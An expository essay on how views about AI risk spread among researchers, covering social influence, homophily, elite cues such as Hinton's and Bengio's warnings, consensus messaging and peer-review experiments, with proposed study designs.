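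The theory is hard to test because it allows for both amplification and its opposite, attenuation, so it can explain either panic or indifference after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict which will happen and why. For example, it could predict that people will alter a message to fit what they already believe, and that listeners will respond to the altered version. Finding that speakers' opinions were unrelated to what they left out, or that listeners responded only to the facts, would count against this prediction. The triclosan results support it, though only modestly for speakers.

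Network experiments contradict the popular idea that alarm always spreads faster than reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network when a disaster might be about to strike. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances travelled faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. Experience seems to affect which message people pass on, and nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe.

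The theory is also difficult to apply to AI. Kasperson and colleagues start from the gap between technical experts' assessment of a risk and the public's reaction to it, but AI experts disagree so widely that there is no agreed assessment to compare anyone's reaction with. If researchers at one laboratory worry more than those at another, it is therefore unclear whether the first group has amplified a small risk or the second has attenuated a large one.

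The theory still suggests how views at different laboratories could diverge. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, a neutral message passed through a group of like-minded people gradually came to match what they already believed. Researchers at two laboratories with different starting views could hear about the same experiment and pass on summaries that seem to confirm what each group already thought.

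### Why similar opinions do not prove influence

Two of the most common reasons for similarity without influence are homophily, the tendency to choose friends and colleagues who already resemble oneself, and shared surroundings. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), both are almost always present in social networks and very hard to remove. In its example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, and someone unaware of the injuries might conclude that one student had influenced the other. In an AI laboratory, shared surroundings include managers and unpublished test results as well as the news.

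Another difficulty is the reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. It arises when researchers try to estimate how much a group's average behaviour affects its members' behaviour. The average is itself made up of the members' behaviour, so it may add no information beyond their other characteristics.

Suppose each researcher's worry depends on how many alarming test results she has seen. In one team, the average is 10 results, but a particular researcher has seen only four. There are two possible explanations for how her colleagues affect her:

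- **Her colleagues' worry affects her.** Everyone's worry score equals the number of results they have seen plus half the team's average worry. The team's average worry is then 20, because 10 + 20/2 = 20, and her score is 4 + 10 = 14.
- **Only her colleagues' evidence affects her.** Everyone's worry score equals the number of results they have seen plus the average number seen by the team, perhaps because colleagues describe their results to each other. Her score is again 4 + 10 = 14.

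A researcher responds to her colleagues' opinions under the first explanation, and only to their evidence under the second. Both explanations predict the same score for everyone in every team, so even a perfect survey could not distinguish between them.

Even tracking friendships over time, to see whether one friend's worry comes before the other's, cannot separate influence from shared causes if people choose their friends partly because of an unmeasured trait that also affects their opinions. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

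Researchers who expect rapid AI progress may tend to become friends, and may also grow more worried whenever a stronger model comes out. Suppose friends never influence each other, and nobody has recorded who expects rapid progress. Ella was worried last year, so she probably expects rapid progress. Farid is her friend, so he probably does too, and he is likely to be worried this year. Ella's past worry predicts Farid's present worry, just as it would if she had influenced him. Controlling for Farid's worry last year does not remove the link, because his past worry is only a rough guide to what he expects.

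Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied the apparent spread of obesity and happiness between friends, had suggested a way to distinguish influence from shared causes. If Ella names Farid as a friend but he does not name her, he should influence her more than she influences him, whereas a shared cause should affect them both in the same way. Shalizi and Thomas tested this in a simulation of 400 people who never influenced each other. A hidden trait affected both their friendships and their outcomes, and people preferred to name friends whose value of the trait was close to average. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, named friends appeared to influence the people who named them more than the reverse, which should have happened in only half the runs.

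Social influence can also be mistaken for the effect of something else. In another of their simulations, people made a random choice and then repeatedly copied their friends, who were usually of the same social type. The choice soon became associated with one of the two types, although type had no effect on it, and in one run the association later reversed. Similarly, researchers in one branch of AI might be more worried than those in another because they copy each other, even if nothing about their work justifies it. People who saw this difference in a survey could easily conclude that the work itself caused it.

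### Ways to separate influence from selection

The obvious solution is to measure the hidden trait. In a study of how an online service spread among instant messaging users, Sinan Aral and colleagues recorded 46 characteristics of the users and their networks, then compared people who were similar except that only one had a friend who already used the service. But any characteristic they didn't record could still have produced some of the apparent influence. A study of AI researchers would need to record beliefs about AI progress, attitudes to risk, political views and much else before the friendships formed.

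The fixed-effects method used in Kenya and Malawi works without measuring the trait, but only if the trait affects a person's answers by the same amount each time. Farid's expectation of rapid progress adds to his worry with every new model, so subtracting last year's answer from this year's would leave that increase in place. Ella's answers would show it too. The method is therefore less convincing for AI risk than for a hazard that changes slowly.

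Another approach is to find a comparison person who resembles the friend but could not have had any influence. Felix Elwert and Christakis used ex-wives as the comparison when they studied what happens to men after their wives die. For AI researchers, the comparison could be someone who accepted a job on the same team but withdrew before starting. If a researcher's views follow her colleagues' earlier views more closely than the earlier views of people who withdrew, selection is a less likely explanation. The two groups would still need to be similar, and they may not be, because people may withdraw out of unease about the laboratory.

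Shalizi and Thomas also suggest calculating the largest effect that homophily could plausibly produce, so that a larger effect would point to influence. They present this as a topic for future research.

Random assignment is more convincing because it stops people from choosing their contacts. If chance decides who shares an office, officemates should start out no more alike than people in different offices. They may still become more alike because they share a manager or hear the same news. To deal with this, researchers can measure everyone's views before they meet and test whether each person moves towards her officemates' initial views. Later events in the office could not have affected those initial views.

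That still does not separate the effect of colleagues' opinions from the effect of evidence, since worried colleagues may also have seen more alarming results. An experiment can separate them by telling a randomly chosen group what their colleagues think, without giving any reasons. But reading colleagues' opinions once is a much weaker experience than working beside someone for a year, so such an experiment may miss much of the influence colleagues have.

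### A study that could measure influence among AI researchers

A study could combine these approaches in a laboratory or research fellowship that takes on many people at once. Before the newcomers arrive, they and the existing staff would anonymously report how large they think the risk from AI is, how much priority they think safety work deserves, and how willing they would be to voice a concern. The organisation would then assign newcomers to offices at random. Everyone would answer the same questions again after three months and a year. This would include people who had left, since those who feel out of place may be the most likely to leave.

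Randomly assigning people to offices is more realistic than randomly assigning them to teams, because managers match people to projects based on their skills and interests. Where random assignment is impossible, a rule unrelated to people's views, such as giving each newcomer the next free desk, might be good enough. Comparing one year's intake with the next would be less reliable, because AI would have changed in between.

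The main analysis would estimate

later view = a + b × (own view before arrival) + c × (average view of assigned colleagues before they met),

where c measures the influence of colleagues. If c were 0.2, working beside people who had rated the importance of safety 10 points higher on a 100-point scale would raise a newcomer's own rating by 2 points. If c were close to zero, any similarity between friends in the organisation would probably have some other cause, though people who share an office may talk less than people who share a project.

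The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose each newcomer has four office colleagues and each person's answers correlate at 0.7 between the two surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the study would need about 400 newcomers. For an effect of 0.45, as in the triclosan experiment, it would need only about 80. These are rough minimums, since people in the same office also affect each other. Most organisations would have to combine several intakes to reach 400.

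Some additions would help explain any influence the study found. A random half of the newcomers could be told the average of their colleagues' anonymous answers, which would show how much knowing colleagues' opinions, without the reasons for them, affects newcomers' own. Asking some questions both anonymously and in a discussion with colleagues would show whether people adjust what they say to fit in. Newcomers could also list the papers and experiments that had changed their minds, although people cannot always identify what persuaded them.

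A study based on co-authorship would be much cheaper, because lists of authors are public. But researchers choose their co-authors, so it would bring back the problem of homophily.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a study with random or nearly random assignment on AI researchers.

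## Elite cues: what happens when prominent people speak

Researchers also hear about AI risk from people they have never worked with. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and researchers around the world knew within a day. Some of them may have become more worried simply because Hinton was. For them, his announcement was an elite cue, a position that a prominent person or group takes publicly and others use as a shortcut to their own opinion.

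Most research on elite cues concerns voters and politicians. Voters need shortcuts because they lack the time or knowledge to work out a view on every issue. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) applies this to climate science, which few voters can assess for themselves. Many follow signals from their party and favourite news outlets instead, with little regard for accuracy.

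The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known theory of how prominent people influence opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People have to receive a message, which depends on how closely they follow the subject, and then accept it, which depends on whether it fits their existing loyalties. But they can only reject a message out of loyalty if they know enough to recognise which side it comes from. People who follow the subject closely are therefore more likely to hear a message, but also better at resisting one from the other side.

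Suppose 90% of the researchers who follow the debate about AI risk closely hear a warning from Hinton, compared with 20% of those who don't. Half of the researchers who trust him on this subject accept the warning if they hear it, so it persuades 45% of the attentive ones and 10% of the inattentive ones. Attentive researchers who side with his critics know which camp he belongs to, and only 5% of those who hear the warning accept it. Inattentive ones are less aware of the camps, and 30% of those who hear it accept it. The warning therefore persuades about 5% of the attentive critics and 6% of the inattentive ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how a prominent statement could divide a well-informed community while hardly dividing people who pay little attention.

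Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news American conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but had no influence on whether they doubted evolution. Scientists agree about both subjects, so a general distrust of science among conservatives who follow the news cannot easily explain the difference. Tesler also compared periods, countries and experimental conditions, and found that opinion on global warming depended strongly on how much ideological rhetoric people encountered.

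### Politicians and public concern about climate change

Americans' worry about climate change rose and fell sharply in the 2000s, while scientists continued to agree about the basic facts. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, cites Gallup polls in which 26% of Americans worried "a great deal" in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, tried to explain these swings. They combined 74 surveys into a single measure of public concern for each quarter from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, campaigning by advocacy groups and the state of the economy. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered too, but it depended largely on those two factors. Scientific information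 had a minimal effect and extreme weather had none.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nine years contain only 36 quarters. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to the analysis, none of their explanations remained statistically significant. They argue that this check can hide real effects in data like theirs, and some statisticians agree. But the importance of elite cues in their results still depends on a disputed choice of method. Politicians may also talk more about climate change when voters are already worried about it.

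In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) compared nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans. They interpret this as a backlash, with Republicans becoming more sceptical because the warnings came from Democrats. ZME Science (2020) quotes their conclusion that Democratic cues "lead, rather than follow" public opinion, which partly answers the worry that politicians were reacting to voters. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online to test whether party cues caused the scepticism.

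A prominent warning can backfire if researchers judge it by whether they trust the speaker. A researcher who distrusts AI companies might hear Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warn about extinction and decide that the whole subject is advertising. This effect may be weaker than in American politics, where party loyalties are unusually strong and easy to recognise, because the camps among AI researchers are probably looser.

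Individual cues may also do very little. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that the party cues in real news stories barely changed most people's views on policy. Both this result and the climate studies could be right if small effects add up over years of repetition. Alternatively, the climate studies may overstate how much politicians matter, because they rely heavily on correlations over time.

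Party cues about AI may be starting to emerge. *How New Issues Become Polarized* found that legislators from both parties broadly supported AI policy in its early years, when neither party had an established position. In a May 2026 poll by Axios (2026) and Harris, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year. Axios suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters. But the poll did not test this, and another possible explanation is that younger voters, who lean Democratic, have more reason to fear for entry-level jobs.

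### Telling people that experts agree

Telling people that most experts agree gives them a cue from a whole group. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of how many scientists agreed rose by more than ten percentage points, while their own belief in climate change and their worry about it rose much less. The team proposed that perceived agreement is a "gateway belief" that changes people's own views first and then their support for policies.

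Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people's values affect their beliefs about risk, objected that the experiment had mainly taught people how much scientists agree. He saw little evidence that the message had changed their own beliefs or their support for policies. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a test of the message in 27 countries. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but it did not increase support for public action. It is less clear how long such effects last, because many of these experiments measured people's views within minutes of showing them a message. Outside an experiment, people also hear from those who deny that there is a consensus.

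*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway idea to AI. In two experiments, messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which went along with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these steps, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. But the messages were about beneficial uses of AI, and the outcome was support for research, so the experiments don't show whether a consensus about danger would make people more worried.

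Experts have no consensus on extinction risk, but an honest message could still report the spread of their estimates. For example, it could give the median answer to AI Impacts' extinction question and the share of respondents who gave much higher figures. Such a message could reduce worry as well as increase it, because someone who puts the risk at 60% would learn that most of the surveyed researchers think it is much lower.

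### Experiments on who warns about AI

To measure the effect of a messenger, an experiment has to give people the same message and change only who it comes from. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Participants read a short text about either the environmental benefits of AI or its environmental costs. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the texts changed it by the following amounts:

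| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Environmental costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People responded strongly to what the text described and hardly at all to its source. The negative texts even lowered their expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. Of the many outcomes the team measured, the messenger made a statistically significant difference only to how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with four kinds of messenger, on home heating, that reached the same conclusion.

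People may still care who warns them about AI, despite this result. The news outlet in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of scientists. Neither messenger was a famous person with known allegiances, the kind for whom Zaller's theory predicts the largest differences. The texts also contained facts that many participants had probably not heard before. Someone who has just learned how much electricity AI uses has less need to rely on the messenger than someone who has to judge the chance of extinction.

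Other studies change the speaker and the message together, so their results cannot show how much the speaker's name mattered. For example, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters about quotations from Altman, Pope Leo XIV and others. It found that 60% agreed with the Pope's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against ordinary people.

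The survey at Harvard has a similar limitation. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people who already knew more about the subject changed their views less (a correlation of −0.38). Very few attendees called themselves experts, and the only experts whose estimates changed became less worried. There was no comparison group, and the design does not separate the effect of Soares's reputation from the effects of his arguments and the discussion that followed.

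The speaker could well matter more when the subject is extinction, but the public may not give AI scientists much authority. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of American adults, found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, largely because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were also less divided along political lines, so their warnings might provoke less of the partisan backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe.

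### Do AI researchers follow their own elite?

Few AI researchers study catastrophic risk, though they can read the technical work themselves and so should need shortcuts less than the public does. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of the AI experts surveyed had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. On catastrophic risk, a specialist in computer vision may be closer to an interested member of the public than to an expert, and may have to rely on people she considers better informed.

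The same survey included an experiment. Participants were randomly assigned one of four short passages, and before and after reading it they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One passage was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount.

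This could mean that experts' views are robust, which is how Severin Field, who ran the survey, interprets it. But only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage. Even if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, comparing two groups of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Five minutes of reading would rarely have an effect that large. The four passages also made different arguments, so even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown whether readers were responding to the author.

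The same problem affects an earlier and better-known study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Gates and Burns sent introductions to AI safety to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Respondents rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. According to Gates, each text had 28 to 30 raters.

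A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, did best. A talk by Vael Gates and an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Participants tended not to like the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted more empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer more technical, less philosophical texts written for them, usually by other machine-learning researchers.

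The ranking could reflect a preference for technical writing rather than the influence of prominent names in the field, since machine-learning researchers tend to write in the style that other machine-learning researchers like. The texts also made different claims. Readers of the post pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction, which makes it easier to agree with. Another comment noted that the two least popular essays might also be the most direct about existential risk.

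One reader suggested giving researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates replied that there would probably not be enough time, money or access to researchers to try this, but that "status is important" already seemed fairly safe to assume, given these results and many anecdotes. The ranking only weakly supports that. Gates is not an AI researcher, yet Gates's talk did better than pieces by Russell and Schulman, two of the most eminent authors on the list. With so few participants per text, though, the order could partly be luck. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey, although many were happy to criticise the talk.

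An experiment could test the influence of prominent names without deceiving participants, which swapping the names on a text would require. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in Science. Researchers could give every participant the same passage from the paper, naming Hinton and Bengio as co-authors to half of them and two less famous co-authors to the other half. Any difference between the groups' later estimates of the risk would come from the names. Participants should also answer the same questions before reading, to show whether they changed their minds or only liked the text.

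### The 2015 list and the 2023 statement

Eminent AI researchers were voicing concern about AI risk long before Hinton left Google. In 2015, when the press was reporting warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, the blogger Scott Alexander compiled a list of AI researchers who took the risks seriously. Their views could matter to a researcher whose reference group is other AI researchers. She might dismiss Hawking as a physicist speaking outside his field, but she could hardly dismiss Stuart Russell, who was on the list, for the same reason.

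*What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes the criteria Alexander used for his list of researchers. He included only highly cited professors at good universities and respected scientists at large companies, and only if they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near-term arrival of superhuman AI. The list could therefore show that such people existed, but not how common they were. Alexander also thought that believers and sceptics mostly agreed, since both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. That is now out of date, because some prominent researchers have called for pauses and even bans. Nobody seems to have measured whether the list changed anyone's mind.

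The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, was a much more visible cue. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. The sentence gives no reasons, so any direct effect on a researcher's estimate of the risk would have to come from seeing who had signed.

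The organisers could also have succeeded without raising people's estimates. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who was already worried might read the names and feel safer speaking, without becoming more worried.

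Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. These figures show how much support the statement had, but not how much the signatures contributed to that support.

Two AI Impacts surveys provide some indirect evidence about researchers, because they ran in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, before and after the statement and Hinton's departure from Google. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome did not change between them, and the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose only from 69% to 70%. Yet the 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans much sooner than the 2022 respondents had, so researchers were changing their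 minds about some things.

This makes it unlikely that the statement caused a large, general rise in concern. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, because answers cluster at round numbers and the 2023 survey included authors from more conferences and journals. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out if the statement alarmed some researchers and irritated others. The surveys did not measure willingness to speak. Some forecasters have since cited a public statement about AI risk as a reason for changing their estimates, so such cues seem to influence some people.

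### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In interviews in May 2023, Hinton said he had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer believed this. He gave mostly technical reasons and said almost nothing about colleagues' opinions. Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but hold much more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost instantly, which people cannot do. He was also impressed that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny.

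Bengio gives other people a larger role in explaining why he changed his mind. He says that before ChatGPT came out, he had read about the dangers and heard about them from worried students, but had ignored them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. He then began to worry about what kind of life his grandson would have, which he describes as a turning point. On this account, the evidence changed his estimate of the risk, and his feelings for his family made him willing to act on it. His students' warnings seem to have had little effect at the time, though they may have helped him recognise what ChatGPT implied.

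Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete. Scientists like to think they follow the evidence, and people are often unaware of what influenced them. Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and became publicly alarmed within months of each other. That is consistent with mutual influence, but both had also just seen the same rapid progress in AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, saw that progress too but remained unconvinced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that he considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero. The field's most famous researchers therefore give opposite cues. If Zaller's theory applies to AI researchers, those who follow the debate will tend to believe whichever of the three they already trusted on related questions.

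Testing whether Hinton and Bengio influenced other researchers would require knowing what those researchers thought before and after the two men spoke. The most useful people to survey would have been Hinton's colleagues at Google and Bengio's at Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal. No such measurements seem to exist, and asking people now what they believed in 2022 would be a poor substitute. An institute that surveyed its staff anonymously every month would have a baseline whenever someone prominent spoke, and could have used it several times during the public appeals of 2026. With such records for 2023, researchers could compare Mila with a similar institute whose leader had not changed his mind. Staff at both had seen ChatGPT, so a larger rise in worry at Mila after Bengio spoke would suggest that his colleagues were also responding to him.

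## Whether experts resist the opinions of other experts

Hinton's colleagues at Google and Bengio's at Mila are trained scientists, so they may be harder to sway than the students and voters in most experiments on social influence. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, discusses several reasons to expect this. Experts should know how good they are at their work, whereas a student who has never assessed a research proposal has to guess whether others are better at it and may rely on stereotypes about who is competent. Experts also have more reason to care about accuracy, because their reputations depend on it. And they usually work on tasks they have years of training in and a record of doing well.

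Even if all of this is true, an expert who knows her own competence and cares about accuracy should still revise her estimate when an equally competent colleague disagrees, because averaging usually makes estimates more reliable. Her expertise might let her tell whether a colleague knows better than she does.

### The experiment with medical faculty

In 2017, Harvard Medical School held a competition for short proposals about health problems that computational methods might help solve. Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to review the 47 entries. About half of the reviewers worked mainly in data science, so the group was slightly more like AI researchers than typical medical faculty are.

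Each reviewer read a proposal and gave it an overall score from 1 to 8. The next screen showed a range of scores, such as "2–5", that the team had invented but presented as coming from other reviewers. The whole range was either above or below the reviewer's own score, so the others all seemed to disagree in the same direction. The team chose the direction at random, except that people who had given a 1 or 2 always saw higher scores and people who had given a 7 or 8 always saw lower ones. The team also randomly attributed the scores to either scientists in a similar field or "data science researchers".

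Reviewers could then change their own score. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own score and could also change it. Nobody knew who the other reviewers were, and the organisers used only the first scores to choose the winners.

| Comparison | How often reviewers revised their score |
|---|---|
| Saw invented scores / saw only their own | 47% / 0% |
| Scores from their own discipline / from another | 48% / 46% |
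| Women compared with men | About 13 percentage points more often |
| Most-cited tenth compared with the less-cited half | About 27 percentage points less often |
| First score was 7–8 / first score was 1–2 | 64% / 24% |

(The paper's abstract gives the gap for the most-cited reviewers as 24 points, while its tables give 26 to 27.)

Almost everyone who revised a score moved it towards the scores they had seen, and nearly nine in ten revisions were by a single point. Across all the reviews with invented scores, reviewers moved an average of about half a point towards a range whose midpoint was typically 2.75 points away. That is a susceptibility of a little under 0.2, compared with 0.45 in the triclosan experiment, although the triclosan figure is probably too high. A reviewer who weighted her own score and the midpoint equally would have moved almost 1.4 points.

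The faculty clearly responded to other people's opinions, but less than if they had simply averaged those opinions with their own. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that students and other novices also tend to give too little weight to advice. Their experiment did not include novices reviewing the same proposals, so it cannot show whether expertise made the faculty more resistant.

The most-cited reviewers, those in the top tenth by h-index, provide the best evidence that experts can resist other experts' opinions without being better judges. The h-index reflects how many of a scientist's papers other researchers have cited often. If these reviewers resisted because they were better judges, their scores should have been more accurate than everyone else's. The experiment didn't measure accuracy directly, so Teplitskiy and colleagues checked how far each reviewer's score was from the average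 score given by the other real reviewers of the same proposal. Reviewers with a higher h-index were no closer to that average. Men were no closer than women either, even though they revised their scores less often.

This casts doubt on the idea that experts know how good they are compared with their colleagues. There is no evidence in the data that the top tenth had better judgement, but the test isn't conclusive, because a brilliant reviewer might disagree with the average precisely when the average is wrong. The top tenth also contained only about 29 people, so the size of their resistance is uncertain.

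Confidence alone also does not easily explain why women revised their scores more often than men. Before seeing any other scores, women and men reported similar confidence in their reviews and knowledge of the topic. Women revised most often when few of the other reviewers on the same proposal were women, and the gap disappeared once women made up somewhat more than half. Teplitskiy and colleagues think people may judge themselves against the colleagues they imagine, and that women in male-dominated fields may imagine colleagues who are more competent than they are.

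People who resist others' opinions more than their colleagues do can pull a group's average towards their own view, like the team leader in the DeGroot example, even if nobody learns anything new. If AI researchers behave like the medical faculty, the field's average estimate of AI risk could move towards the views of its most famous members, whether or not they have special insight into catastrophes.

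The discipline of the other reviewers made almost no difference, which is mildly surprising because people often trust members of their own group more. The proposals combined medicine and computing, so both disciplines had something relevant to say. Trust in one's own group may also have been offset by the value of an outside opinion, since someone from another field is less likely to share your mistakes. Or the reviewers may have ignored the label giving the others' discipline. It would be risky to conclude that machine-learning researchers listen equally to colleagues, philosophers and policy specialists about AI risk.

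### What a revised score shows about belief

Revising a score is a behaviour, and a change of belief is only one possible reason for it.

The control group helps rule out the possibility that reviewers revised their scores just because they were invited to. With only 30 reviews, a true revision rate of up to about 10% could have produced no revisions, but that is still far below 47%. Anonymity also makes it less likely that reviewers were seeking approval, so the influence was probably more informational than normative. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that a habit of fitting in could still affect people when nobody is watching.

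A reviewer could also change her score without changing her opinion of the proposal. Suppose she thinks a proposal is good and gives it a 7, then sees that the other reviewers gave it between 3 and 5. She might conclude that they reserve a 7 for outstanding work, and lower her score to 6 to match how they use the scale. The same could happen when AI researchers rate their concern as "substantial" or "extreme". This is less of a problem for probabilities, since 10% is supposed to mean the same thing to everyone.

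On the other hand, a reviewer who kept the same score may have changed her mind a little. Reviewers could give only whole numbers, so one whose private estimate fell from 6 to 5.6 would still have given a 6. She might also have become less sure of her score without changing it. The share of reviewers who changed their beliefs could therefore be higher or lower than 47%.

The experiment also does not show how long any change lasted, because the team gave reviewers one chance to revise and did not ask them again. The scores were invented, so moving towards them could have made reviewers more accurate only by luck. The design is good for detecting influence, but it does not show whether experts are right to let real colleagues influence them.

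### Why criticism may carry more weight

Reviewers who had given a very high score were much more likely to lower it than those who had given a very low score were to raise it. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) examined this by combining the first experiment with a new one, a competition on microbes in the human body. The new competition offered up to $50,000 for each of five projects, compared with $1,000 or less in the first. It added 50 proposals and 92 reviewers, for a total of 97 proposals and 369 reviewers. The new reviewers assessed almost four proposals each on average, so the team could observe how the same person responded to different kinds of scores.

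In both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by more points after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones. The first experiment alone is weak evidence for this. Among reviewers who had given a middling score of 3 to 6, and were randomly shown either higher or lower scores, about half revised in each case. The difference in how often people revised came from the ends of the scale, where the direction was not random. The second experiment makes the finding more credible because it involved different people and much more money.

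The new reviewers also wrote confidential comments explaining their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores tended to look for more weaknesses in the proposal. Those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about their confidence in their first judgement or their consistency with the other reviewers. Knowing that colleagues disagree can therefore affect which evidence an expert looks for. A reviewer may be persuaded by a real flaw she found herself, but she might not have looked for it if the others had liked the proposal.

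Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists associate criticism with expertise and worry about seeming too lenient. The effect on opinions about AI risk is hard to predict, because a researcher can criticise a new model as dangerous or criticise that warning as speculative. Laboratories probably differ in which criticism they see as more rigorous.

*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, an earlier version of the same paper, adds that reviewers responded about equally to people who were intellectually similar to them and people who were not.

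### Experiments on reviewers of AI research

Most reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences, are AI researchers. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi et al., 2020) tested whether the first person to speak in these reviewers' discussions had too much influence on the outcome.

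ICML reviewers first assess a paper independently and score it, in 2020 on a scale from 1 to 6. After the paper's authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers read each other's assessments and discuss them. Stelmakh and colleagues chose 1,544 borderline papers with mixed scores. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative reviewer to join later. For the rest, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers every time mattered because otherwise the two groups of papers could have differed in who took part in the discussion as well as in who spoke first.

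The requests worked fairly well, since the reviewer who opened the discussion had originally given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The average score barely changed in either group.

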